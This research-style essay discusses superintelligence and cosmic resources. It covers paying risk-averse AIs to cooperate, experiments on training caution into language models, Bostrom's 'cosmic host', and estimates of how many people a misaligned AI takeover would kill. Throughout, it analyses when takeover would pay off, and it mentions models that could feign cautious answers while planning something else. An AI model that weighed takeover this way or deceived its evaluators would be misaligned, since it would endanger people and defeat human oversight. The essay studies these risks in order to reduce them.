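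Safety research is harder to pay for, because people may not be able to tell good advice from advice that merely sounds good. An AI whose wage depended on pleasing people might flatter them. Forethought suggests paying for such work later, when people can judge it better. An AI that would accept $394 now would want about $633 if it had to wait five years. Developers could combine a basic wage for cooperating with a later bonus for good research, so the AI would benefit if people survived to check its work.

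### Four ways the limit could fail

A cautious agent might take over to prevent catastrophes, since the universe would be safer under its control. Forethought replies that such an agent cares almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing it. Suppose there is a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe, which the agent could eliminate by taking over or mitigate with money people pay it for cooperating. If a takeover attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, it leaves a 10 percent chance of an unmitigated catastrophe. If the agent cooperates and there is a 51 percent chance that people pay, the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe is 9.8 percent. The agent therefore cooperates, as long as the payment is large enough and it can still spend the money after the catastrophe begins.

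The agent might instead reason its way out of caution if it notices that preferring a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe seems absurd. Forethought answers that the preference is consistent, so nobody could exploit it through a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Repeating a gamble doesn't change the agent's mind either. Offered a thousand coin flips that each pay $100 on a win, it would value them at about $38,000 and take a sure $40,000 instead, although the chance of the flips paying less than $40,000 is under one in a billion. Consistency removes one reason for the agent to change its preferences, but the agent might still change them on reflection.

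A patient agent could cooperate until it was almost certain that a takeover would succeed. With $800, Forethought's example agent has a utility of 0.9997, so it would risk that money on a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.97 percent. A powerful enough agent might have that good a chance. But even a takeover that was sure to succeed would raise its utility by only 0.0003, so a slight reluctance to break the law could be enough to stop it. Diminishing value therefore works best when combined with another restraint, which can be weak.

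Forethought accepts that payment may not restrain extremely powerful systems. It hopes to make deals with weaker ones first, including the same systems earlier in training, when they can't tell whether an apparent chance to take over is a test. Developers could pay them to reveal their real goals and to help with safety research. Critics reply that a linear agent might rebel early, fail and give a clear warning, whereas a cautious one would stay quiet. But an early rebellion might succeed, and developers could learn about a cautious agent's goals more safely by giving it a little money and watching what it buys.

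Threats are a more serious problem, because the exponential function is bounded above but not below. Forethought imagines an agent that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. With α at 0.01 per paperclip, it would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, so anyone able to make red paperclips could try to blackmail it.

Forethought argues that outsiders would struggle to bribe such an agent, because it would trust its developers more and couldn't rule out that an outsider's offer was a test. If it thought its developers had a 51 percent chance of paying it $394, it would not give that up for a 50 percent chance of getting the whole universe from an outsider. The argument works less well for threats, because the agent's utility soon stops rising as a bribe grows but keeps falling as a threat grows. An outsider could therefore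 make up for low credibility by threatening something worse. Putting a floor on the agent's utility would limit the force of such threats, although an outsider could still threaten to leave it with nothing.

### Training on small gambles

Developers can safely offer an AI only small gambles in training, but the AI would have to stay cautious even when the prize was the universe. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested whether caution carries over in this way. They trained language models on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on hypothetical prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the largest gambles, one option represented cooperating with people for modest pay and another represented a risky rebellion.

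Before training, Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate in about 2 percent of these cases. The rate rose to around 70 percent when the model learned from worked examples, with or without extra questions in which the best options tied. It reached 52 percent when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 percent when researchers adjusted its internal activity while it ran. Models from two other families and other sizes of Qwen showed similar effects.

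Caution therefore carried over well beyond the prizes used in training, but not reliably enough to serve as a safety net. Even with the best methods, the model failed to cooperate about 30 percent of the time. At that rate, an AI with ten opportunities to rebel would cooperate in all ten only about 3 percent of the time, assuming each choice was independent.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that September, used a different kind of training. It started with 12 short descriptions of a cautious character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". For each description, one copy of a model answered open-ended questions without the description and was trained to answer more like a copy that was given it. The questions covered subjects such as personal finance and charity, but none presented a menu of gambles with stated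 odds, as the test did.

One test question gave the AI a bank balance of $70,000 and two options. The first had an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000, and the second had a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble failed, the AI would lose its whole balance. The second is worth almost 50 times as much on average, but the target agent takes the first because it is less likely to lose everything.

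The table shows the percentage of the time each model made the target choice at the highest stakes. The last column gives the best result from the methods Zhang and colleagues trained directly on gambles, as Dhoot and colleagues reproduced them.

| Model | Before training | Average of 12 characters | Best character | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 68.5 |
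| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0 | 78.0 | 88.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 70.1 | 96.5 | 86.5 |

The two Gemma models learned the character far better than the Qwen models did. Picking the best of 12 characters after seeing the results also makes the method look more dependable than it is, because a developer would have to choose a character before facing the real takeover opportunity.

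The most successful Gemma character was also too cautious. The larger Gemma model turned down small, safe thefts in favour of better gambles 82 percent of the time before training, but only 61.5 percent of the time afterwards. In another test, it rejected every gamble that was just good enough for the target agent to accept. Its caution carried over to choices about computing time but not to those about saving lives, where its score stayed at about 15 percent.

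Training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, though it hadn't targeted that preference. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of preferring them rose from 33 percent to between 68 and 78 percent, depending on the character. Impatience might make an agent less interested in distant galaxies, but it could also lead the agent to neglect long-term harm.

Ordinary safety training may already make models somewhat cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion in economic decisions across 50 language models. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. They warn that such training could also discourage worthwhile risks.

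In all these experiments, models answered questions about imaginary choices. A system that expected developers to reward cautious answers could give such answers while planning something else. Forethought hopes that caution is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can deceive in this way, and suggests using real payments in training. The evidence so far justifies further experiments, but not relying on a model's caution to prevent a takeover.

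### Serving everyone's interests

Even if an AI built to make paperclips rarely rebels, its goal is still to make paperclips. Developers might prefer an agent whose goals are worth achieving, and one natural choice is to have it serve everyone's interests. Whether that goal is local or cosmic depends on whose interests are included.

Suppose the goal covers the roughly eight billion people now alive, and each person's wellbeing, as a fraction of its maximum, is R/(R + k), where R is the person's resources and k is one star. Bringing everyone to 90 percent of their maximum would take nine stars each, or 72 billion in total, which is less than a third of the Milky Way. Dividing all 10²⁰ reachable stars equally would give each person more than 12 billion, but could add only the remaining 10 percent.

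Bostrom estimates that each star can support ten billion more people. If the goal also covers everyone who could exist, the total needs it covers rise in proportion to the number of stars, even if each person's needs are modest. Designers who include possible people would therefore make the goal cosmic in scale and take a side on the total view in population ethics.

People's ambitions also differ. If the agent added up everyone's satisfaction and one person wanted endless monuments, that person could end up with nearly all the stars once everyone else had enough. Giving people shares of the stars would prevent this, though they would still have to agree on the shares.

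Building in a goal of serving everyone's interests can also be dangerous if the agent is extremely cautious. Forethought warns that an agent that cared only about human welfare, and had the attitude to risk Forethought recommends, might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. It advises constraining any concern for welfare with respect for laws, rules and human instructions. Even without this caution, an agent that cared only about welfare might abandon its assigned work to start a charity.

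### Deferring to a cosmic host

Humans may not be the only ones whose interests matter. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that a superintelligence from Earth should respect the norms of a "cosmic host", the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. The host might include advanced civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or people running a simulation that contains us.

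Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists because it could exist in several ways. If we live in a simulation, someone built it. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply other universes, and some religions describe beings that would qualify. Humans could also create the first members by building superintelligence. None of this requires aliens nearby, and Bostrom is unsure whether anyone else lives in the observable universe.

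A distant host might still affect us. A superintelligence from Earth could meet other civilisations later, or, if we live in a simulation, its builders could intervene. More speculatively, civilisations that never meet could predict one another's behaviour. One might look after something we care about in its own region if it expected us to do the same for something it cares about here. Where such links exist, we would have a self-interested reason to respect the host's norms.

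There could also be moral reasons. Bostrom compares us to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. The traveller may be strong enough to close it but still have reason to leave it open. Such shared norms might be part of what morality is. Or, if moral truths don't depend on anyone's agreement, beings that know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about right and wrong.

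Bostrom concludes from this that we should build a "good cosmic citizen", a superintelligence that cooperates with others and doesn't push its own goals too hard. It could use some resources for its own purposes, but it wouldn't decide alone how much influence each civilisation deserves. Allocating votes by person, by civilisation or by unit of energy would lead to very different results, and it wouldn't be our place to impose one of these systems. Building an AI that modest resources would satisfy might achieve much of this, and might be easier than aligning it fully with human wishes.

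If every member of the host wanted high rewards for itself, a new agent with the same kind of goal would do nothing for them, because it would want high rewards for itself. They might prefer a newcomer that wanted existing members to get high rewards.

Bostrom also suspects that the host would want us to build superintelligence, since a cooperative one could discover and follow the host's norms. The host might then tolerate a developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures, but worry about a worldwide ban that could become permanent. This is another reason to build superintelligence eventually, but little reason to hurry.

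Commentators in 2026 have questioned the paper's assumptions. For its argument to work, other civilisations must exist, care about regions they don't control and agree on enough to have shared norms. Those norms must also have some claim on us, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five assumptions had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent.

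Agreement may be especially difficult across large distances, because civilisations would have to wait thousands or millions of years for replies and could rarely check whether others kept their promises. If one civilisation were much stronger than the rest, its demands might be commands instead of shared norms, and we could then have a reason to obey out of caution but no moral reason. The civilisations that try to influence others may also be unrepresentative, since many could prefer to stay quiet or leave others alone. Minds with very different histories might also reason too differently to predict one another.

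An instruction to defer could be dangerous even if a host exists. People could not independently check a superintelligence's conclusions about what unseen beings wanted. If it decided that they would prefer Earth's resources to go to something else, it would defer to them even if this harmed us. Bostrom imagines that an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host wanted it to, but the same disposition could lead it to sacrifice people.

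Developers don't have to accept the whole argument to build an AI that has modest goals and will negotiate with anyone it meets. They could also give possible cosmic norms very little weight at first and increase that weight only if evidence of other civilisations appeared. They would also keep protections for people in place, which no guess about a host could override.

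## Judging whether Earth would be spared

Nearly everything that a superintelligence could use for a cosmic goal lies beyond Earth. Some people therefore argue that it would have no need of one small planet and would leave Earth alone, even if nobody had managed to make it care about people. The argument is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* in reply to it.

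### Earth's share of the sunlight

From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of radius r at a distance d. The share of sunlight that lands on it is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πr² / 4πd² = (r/2d)².

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, because its radius is about 6,370 kilometres and the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away. Suppose a superintelligence enclosed the Sun in collectors because more energy would always serve one of its goals. If it let Earth's sunlight through, it would lose less than a billionth of the energy it could collect.

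Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. The share is the same, and Arnault would refuse. He could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but only if he wanted it, and the size of his fortune would have almost nothing to do with that decision. Even if he gave out $77 at a time at random until his money ran out, he could fund only about 2.2 billion of the countless things that cost $77, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

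Most people don't keep 41 stones in the house or feed sugar to the nearest anthill, though either would cost them almost nothing. These examples come from *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes much more sunlight than the food contains, but Earth's sunlight would still be enough for an agent that wanted to keep people alive. The size of space alone doesn't protect people, because an agent that didn't care about them could control every reachable galaxy and still not keep them alive.

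Leaving a gap in the collectors would also take some work. Collectors inside Earth's orbit circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so they would keep drifting across the gap unless something steered them around it. They would also give off infrared heat, which could overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Because the Sun is not a point, a gap that left its whole face visible from Earth would have to be much wider than the beam that lands here. In a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would take up about 1/70,000 of the surface, although collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed Earth. A civilisation that could build the swarm could surely do all this, but it would need a reason to do it.

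### Why trade would not be enough

People might hope to trade with a superintelligence for sunlight. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
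|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making buns and hot dogs.

The law compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if taking Sylvania's fields would save two, Freedonia would do better by taking them. The calculation leaves out conquest because it assumes both countries keep their land and workers. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and their numbers fell dramatically.

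For trade to protect Earth, people would have to offer a superintelligence more than it could gain by taking Earth's sunlight and matter for its own use. That is unlikely if the superintelligence can build machines that do human work better on less energy. Trade could still help early on, while the AI needed human workers or risked losing a fight, but after that people would have little left to bargain with.

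### Why time costs more than territory

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much keeping people alive would slow an AI down. An AI could build up industry on Earth until it was able to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It would not save the rest of the biosphere, since the AI might boil the oceans while people were in the shelters. In the comments, Greenblatt adds that sparing Earth itself and doing more of the building in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

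We can calculate how much an agent whose goal is linear in resources would lose from these delays. There are 2 × 10²⁰ stars in reach, and one part in 5 billion becomes unreachable each year, so a year's delay loses 4 × 10¹⁰ stars, or more than one every millisecond.

| What the agent gives up | Cost in stars | Share of all reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system, for ever | 1 | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
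| One month | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Three years | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A year's delay therefore means losing the equivalent of 40 billion solar systems. An AI that used the solar system to launch its probes would lose almost nothing by handing it back afterwards. But if it left the planets alone from the start and built its first large base at the nearest other star, the journey at half the speed of light would take more than eight years and put over 300 billion stars out of reach.

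Counting the starlight wasted during a year's delay would raise the loss by half, to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total, if stars stayed useful for ten billion years. If they stayed useful for only one billion years, the loss would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ of the total.

Delay is still the main source of loss under most of the lower estimates of how far probes could travel. The last two rows of the next table include only lost starlight, because no star in the Milky Way will move out of reach.

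| Farthest that probes can go | Stars in reach | Cost of one year's delay, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent of light speed | 2 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 percent of light speed, coasting | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| A steady 10 percent of light speed | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Milky Way only, stars useful for 10 billion years | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 25 |
| Milky Way only, stars useful for 100 trillion years | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.0025 |

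Even if rival civilisations left only 10¹⁵ stars for probes from Earth, a year's delay would lose the agent at least 200,000 of them, and more if the rivals took stars it was slow to claim. If probes can't leave the Milky Way, a year's delay is a bigger loss than giving up the solar system only if stars stay useful for less than about 250 billion years. If they stay useful for longer, giving up the solar system is the bigger loss, though it is still only one star in 250 billion.

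Sparing Earth would mean giving up a large share of the available resources only if the agent couldn't leave the solar system. Earth contains about half the material in the four rocky planets, so a confined agent that needed rock and metal would lose a great deal by sparing it. The hopeful argument is therefore right that an agent with access to a vast universe would lose little by sparing Earth, but the agent would still have to be willing to accept that loss.

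### A concern of one part in a trillion

In 2023, Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated online whether an AI that had taken over might care about existing people just enough to keep them alive. Christiano had helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback.

Christiano argued that people care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and would set aside far more than a millionth of their resources to protect them. Humans are our only example of minds this intelligent, so it would be surprising to be confident that an AI would care less than a millionth as much, or under one part in a trillion of its resources. A mind with many separate wants also has many chances to have one that concerns the creatures around it, much as Yudkowsky expects one to favour more energy.

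Training might also encourage some concern for people, because AI systems learn by imitating human writing and developers reward them for acting kindly. The objection Christiano took most seriously is that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. That further training might remove any kindness that got in the way. But this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, and a concern of one part in a trillion would hardly ever affect the AI's choices there.

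A trillionth of 2 × 10²⁰ stars is 200 million stars, far more than eight billion people could need. But an agent willing to lose only a trillionth of its resources could delay its expansion by less than two days, while one willing to lose a billionth could wait five years. The first agent could give people an enormous territory later, but might not wait long enough to get them into shelters. It might instead scan their brains and run the scans as computer programs, which Greenblatt thinks could take about a trillionth of all resources. Christiano similarly thought that the difference between preserving people and preserving scans mattered if the agent would give up only a trillionth, but that nobody would need to die if it would give up a billionth.

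Soares accepted that people might have a pleasant future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling their preferences in exactly the right way, but doubted that it would choose that way. It might instead grant everyone's wishes, and all but the most careful people would ruin themselves. A baby's preferences are even harder to interpret, because the AI would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

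Soares also thought an AI might use the same resources for something close to what people want but better by its own standards. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if it could instead help fish develop until they understood friendship. An AI might similarly replace people with creatures it found more appealing, or change people until they no longer recognised themselves.

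Christiano replied that someone who wants to help usually asks, and tries something else if the answer is no. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to die. Soares worried less about help that people would refuse than about a series of changes that they would accept one at a time, but that would leave them in a state they would never have chosen. The debate made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people and alter them instead of killing them.

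Another participant doubted that concern for existing creatures would survive reflection. People once cared about pleasing gods, and many stopped when they lost their belief. A superintelligence might decide that "existing people" was an equally confused category, or that people who could exist had just as strong a claim. Christiano didn't expect humans to abandon nearly all their concern for those already alive, even after long reflection. That is some evidence about reflection in general, but an AI might start with different values and reason about them differently.

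It also matters whether an AI that cares about people would set aside a share of its resources for them or give them a fixed value to weigh against other uses. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples, but just buys peaches. Likewise, an AI might like having people around but always prefer another galaxy.

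Another reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit for each death and gains 1,000 units from each star. The reader thought that such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing everyone, but the eight billion units it would lose by doing so are worth only eight million stars, and delay loses that many in under two hours. A linear agent would have to value each life at about 0.4 of a star to accept a month's delay, and at five stars to accept a year's.

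Greenblatt replied in the comments that by "slight concern" he meant being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. People often care in this way. Even fairly committed utilitarians, who want to produce as much wellbeing as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The first commenter thought a superintelligence was much less likely to care in this way, because ignoring the scale of its options would make it worse at many tasks.

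A rule against killing people would avoid the problem, since the agent would follow it without comparing the value of human lives with that of stars. The debate has therefore not settled how much concern for people training would produce or what form it would take.

### Greenblatt's estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt estimates what would happen if misaligned AIs, meaning ones that badly violate their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. The notes describe three ways such a takeover could kill people. Industry could expand until Earth was uninhabitable. AIs could actively want to kill people or change them in ways as bad as death, perhaps because training gave them odd preferences about humans. AIs could also kill people to gain or keep power.

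| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including extinction |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | A quarter of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive fails to save them. This gives about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt raises the estimate slightly because some AIs might care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly.

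A small motive to spare Earth could fail for several reasons. An AI that discounted the future by 10 percent a year would lose almost 1 percent of the future's value by waiting a month, far more than the fraction of galaxies lost. But such an AI would also gain less from a takeover, so a smaller offer could persuade it not to attempt one. AIs might race one another for resources, and any that stopped to build shelters would fall far behind. Or an AI might never act on such a low priority, much as large organisations neglect things they would mildly like to do.

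Aweak motive to spare people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might release a virus to stop people from fighting back. Soares has pointed out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which would give the first a reason to remove them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that the outcome could be less deadly once the AI is far enough ahead, because it could then contain any danger from people using few resources. The AI would still have to value their survival somewhat, as humans might value the survival of a civilisation of intelligent octopuses.

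Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from an AI takeover draws partly on human coups, which often kill relatively few people. Commenters objected that coup leaders usually need people to govern, or at least foreign buyers who might impose sanctions after a massacre, while an AI with its own robots would need neither. Greenblatt answered that an AI gaining power gradually might have little to gain from mass killing, which could provoke a stronger response. The comparison with coups is weakest for an AI that must win quickly and can already run its own factories.

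Greenblatt estimated an overall 25 percent chance of extinction. He estimated that about 35 percent of people would die on average in the other 75 percent of cases, so the expected share of people killed is about half. Christiano also gave a figure of about 50 percent, but for the chance that a takeover kills billions of people. Soares was much more pessimistic and was unsure whether to be more than 90 percent confident that people would end up dead.

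Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In the later discussion, the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills most people, or does something similarly bad to them, rose from about 25 to about 35 percent. None of these numbers comes from observed takeovers, so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. They depend heavily on how likely an AI is to have some motive to spare people, and hardly at all on Earth being a tiny part of the solar system.

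The definition of death also affects the totals. Greenblatt doesn't count a brain scan as death if the person consents to it or would accept it on reflection, but many people would still consider it death. Even if everybody survived, people would have lost control of Earth and of nearly everything beyond it.

### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive because it expected to meet aliens who cared about humanity's survival and would give it resources in return. More speculatively, it might spare people as its part in an exchange like those Bostrom imagines between civilisations that never meet. Greenblatt gives such trades more weight than the AI's own kindness. In the later comments, he put the chance at about 35 percent that an AI would care enough on its own to use one ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive, and at about 75 percent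 that trade would give it enough reason to do so. The second figure assumes that the AI cares about such trades and that nobody offers more for a different outcome.

The civilisations that contributed resources to rescue humanity would not have to be typical. The universe might contain vast numbers of civilisations, and a small fraction of them could provide enough if each gave a little. But they would have to care about the particular people being rescued. A civilisation that wanted more happy lives could create them at home with fewer resources than it would take to rescue humanity, and one that was merely curious might be satisfied with a scan.

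Some buyers might pay for people to live freely around their own star, and others for a zoo or an unchanging record of humanity. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death. A commenter replied that storing scans of people would keep more buyers interested, because the AI could later rebuild people for anyone who wanted them alive. Soares thought such a sale was too specific an outcome to be more than 50 percent likely, and expected most versions of it to involve something that people would call death.

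The AI would have to decide early, because sparing people would set it back mostly through delay at the start, before it had built the huge computers it might use to find out whether other civilisations exist and what they would trade for. If it scanned everyone's brain first, it could postpone the decision and keep expanding, so the possibility of a later trade gives it more reason to preserve people's brain patterns than to keep them alive.

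## Counting the harms expansion could bring

People could survive the arrival of superintelligence, settle other worlds and still end up with a worse future than if everyone had stayed on Earth. Settlers might fight one another, trigger disasters that spread from star to star, create vast numbers of suffering minds, or use up the resources they find in a race to find more.

### War between settlements

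The philosopher Torres argued in 2018 that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Torres writes in Nautilus that settlers on different worlds would gradually become different species, partly through natural selection but mostly by altering their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would also drift apart. One species might come to doubt that another was conscious, and so see nothing wrong with harming it.

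Mistrust could then lead to a war that nobody wanted. If one world builds defences, its neighbour may suspect preparations for an attack and arm itself, which seems to confirm the first world's fears. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Thomas Hobbes thought individuals could escape a similar trap by accepting a state strong enough to keep the peace, which he called Leviathan. Torres doubts that any government could do this across interstellar distances. A call for help from the star Gliese 581 would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would need another 80 years to get there.

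Threats of retaliation might not deter attacks either. With perhaps billions of species in space, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and a world that feared a future attack might strike first. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reports that Torres would choose the policy with the least bad worst case, and so values every second of delay in settling space.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) replies that Hobbes was describing animals shaped by natural selection. Minds that ran as software and copied themselves would have no genes to pass on and little reason to favour kin or defend territory. They could still disagree about goals and ideology, but Ćirković thinks that anyone who expects these disagreements to cause wars has to show why.

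Ćirković also argues that interstellar war would rarely be worth fighting. Defenders could concentrate their forces more easily than invaders and could destroy whatever the invaders wanted, while billions of other stars would be undefended. Zealots would find it easier to broadcast their beliefs than to send an army. Like Rendall, Philosophical Disquisitions predicts that isolated colonies would have little to fight over.

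These are good reasons not to expect wars of plunder, but Torres has in mind an attacker who strikes out of fear. How much there is to fear depends partly on the speed of a neighbour's weapons. If a neighbour 20 light years away launched a projectile at half of light speed, the light from the launch would arrive 20 years before the projectile. At 99 percent of light speed, the warning would shrink to about ten weeks. A one-tonne projectile at that speed would carry as much energy as 130,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons combined.

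Torres has also imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if their entire mass became energy. This makes a galactic weapon implausible, but a weapon that could destroy one planet would be enough to start the spiral. Settlers could protect themselves by living in many small, scattered habitats, which would be much harder to hit than a planet.

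Ćirković's argument about natural selection has a weakness. He expects advanced minds to escape natural selection, but he also argues that an agent that wanted as many spaceships as possible would outcompete one that wanted paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values. If selection among settlers is strong enough to favor agents that want spaceships, it might also favor agents that are willing to strike first.

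Ćirković's most persuasive point is that staying on Earth wouldn't prevent people from diverging. They could alter their minds just as radically there, and their enemies would be much closer. If diversity is dangerous enough to rule out settling space, it also seems to justify suppressing diversity on Earth, and he blames many of history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. He adds that if other civilisations exist, they could settle the galaxy anyway and leave an undefended Earth at their mercy. Torres's argument explicitly assumes that no other civilisations exist.

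Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) concentrates on dangers within the solar system. Deudney points out that rockets have already made war more dangerous, because long-range missiles pass through space and can deliver nuclear weapons to another continent in about half an hour. Settlement would add new rivals and weapons. For example, people who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second can shift its position by more than Earth's radius after ten years. An asteroid one kilometre wide would typically hit with the energy of about 60,000 megatons of TNT.

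An asteroid would be a poor weapon for most purposes, since astronomers might have years to notice the change of course and push it back. But distance helps defenders much less within the solar system than between stars. Ćirković calls it naive to expect a Martian colony to lead to deadly conflict, partly because signals would take only minutes to get there. However, the proximity that would let Earth and Mars negotiate would also let them threaten each other.

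### Disasters that could spread from one star system

Some disasters, unlike wars, might spread from world to world by themselves. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists several that might destroy a civilisation of any size. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if a small region dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Others include self-copying weapons, hostile superintelligences and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

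One settlement would be enough to start such a disaster. It might do so by accident, but JordanStone thinks the likeliest motive is a wish to end suffering across the galaxy. If each of N star systems has an independent chance p of starting a disaster each century, the chance of at least one within t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

The table shows how quickly a tiny risk adds up.

| Chance per system per century | One system for a billion years | Ten billion systems for a million years | Ten billion systems for a billion years |
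|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000001% | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.000000001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

The calculation assumes that each system's risk is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all the systems run on the same carefully tested design, with a 90 percent chance that every system is perfectly safe and a 10 percent chance that each has a one-in-a-trillion risk of causing disaster per century. The chance of disaster within a million years is then about 10 percent. If each system had the same average risk but the risks were independent, disaster would be nearly certain.

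Certainty also depends on the risk staying above some minimum. If the whole civilisation's risk started at 1 percent a century and halved every century, the total would never exceed about 2 percent. People might lower the risk this way by learning which experiments to avoid, although a single system that refused to cooperate could undo much of the benefit.

It is also unclear whether the disasters are physically possible. JordanStone guesses the chance that each one could happen and the chance that it would then end a galactic civilisation. For strange matter, the guesses are 20 and 80 percent. If the ten listed disasters are independent, these guesses imply a 99.6 percent chance that at least one is a real threat. Excluding self-copying machines, superintelligence and hostile aliens from the list lowers the figure to about 74 percent.

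Those three are also among the threats a civilisation might be able to fight off. One commenter on JordanStone's essay objected that most of the disasters either can be defended against or depend on shaky physics. JordanStone expects attack to beat defence eventually, because destroying things is easier than protecting them, and suspects that the list omits more than half of the real dangers.

Vacuum decay is the hardest case, because no known defence could stop it. In a survey, 20 physicists gave an average chance of 46 percent that empty space could decay at all, and 19 percent that, if it could, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay. Multiplying these averages gives an overall chance of about 9 percent, but the respondents disagreed sharply about the second question. Eleven put the chance of triggering decay at zero, some because the extreme conditions of the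 early universe would already have done so. Five put it at 90 percent or more, because they expected a determined civilisation to manage anything that physics allows.

Even a disaster moving at light speed couldn't reach everyone if it started late enough. Another reader of JordanStone's essay suggested that probes flying apart at nearly light speed could make complete extinction impossible. The accelerating expansion of our universe would carry the most distant colonies out of the disaster's reach, though they would still be in danger from their own neighbours. In a universe that stayed the same size, light would eventually catch any slower probe.

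### More minds that could suffer

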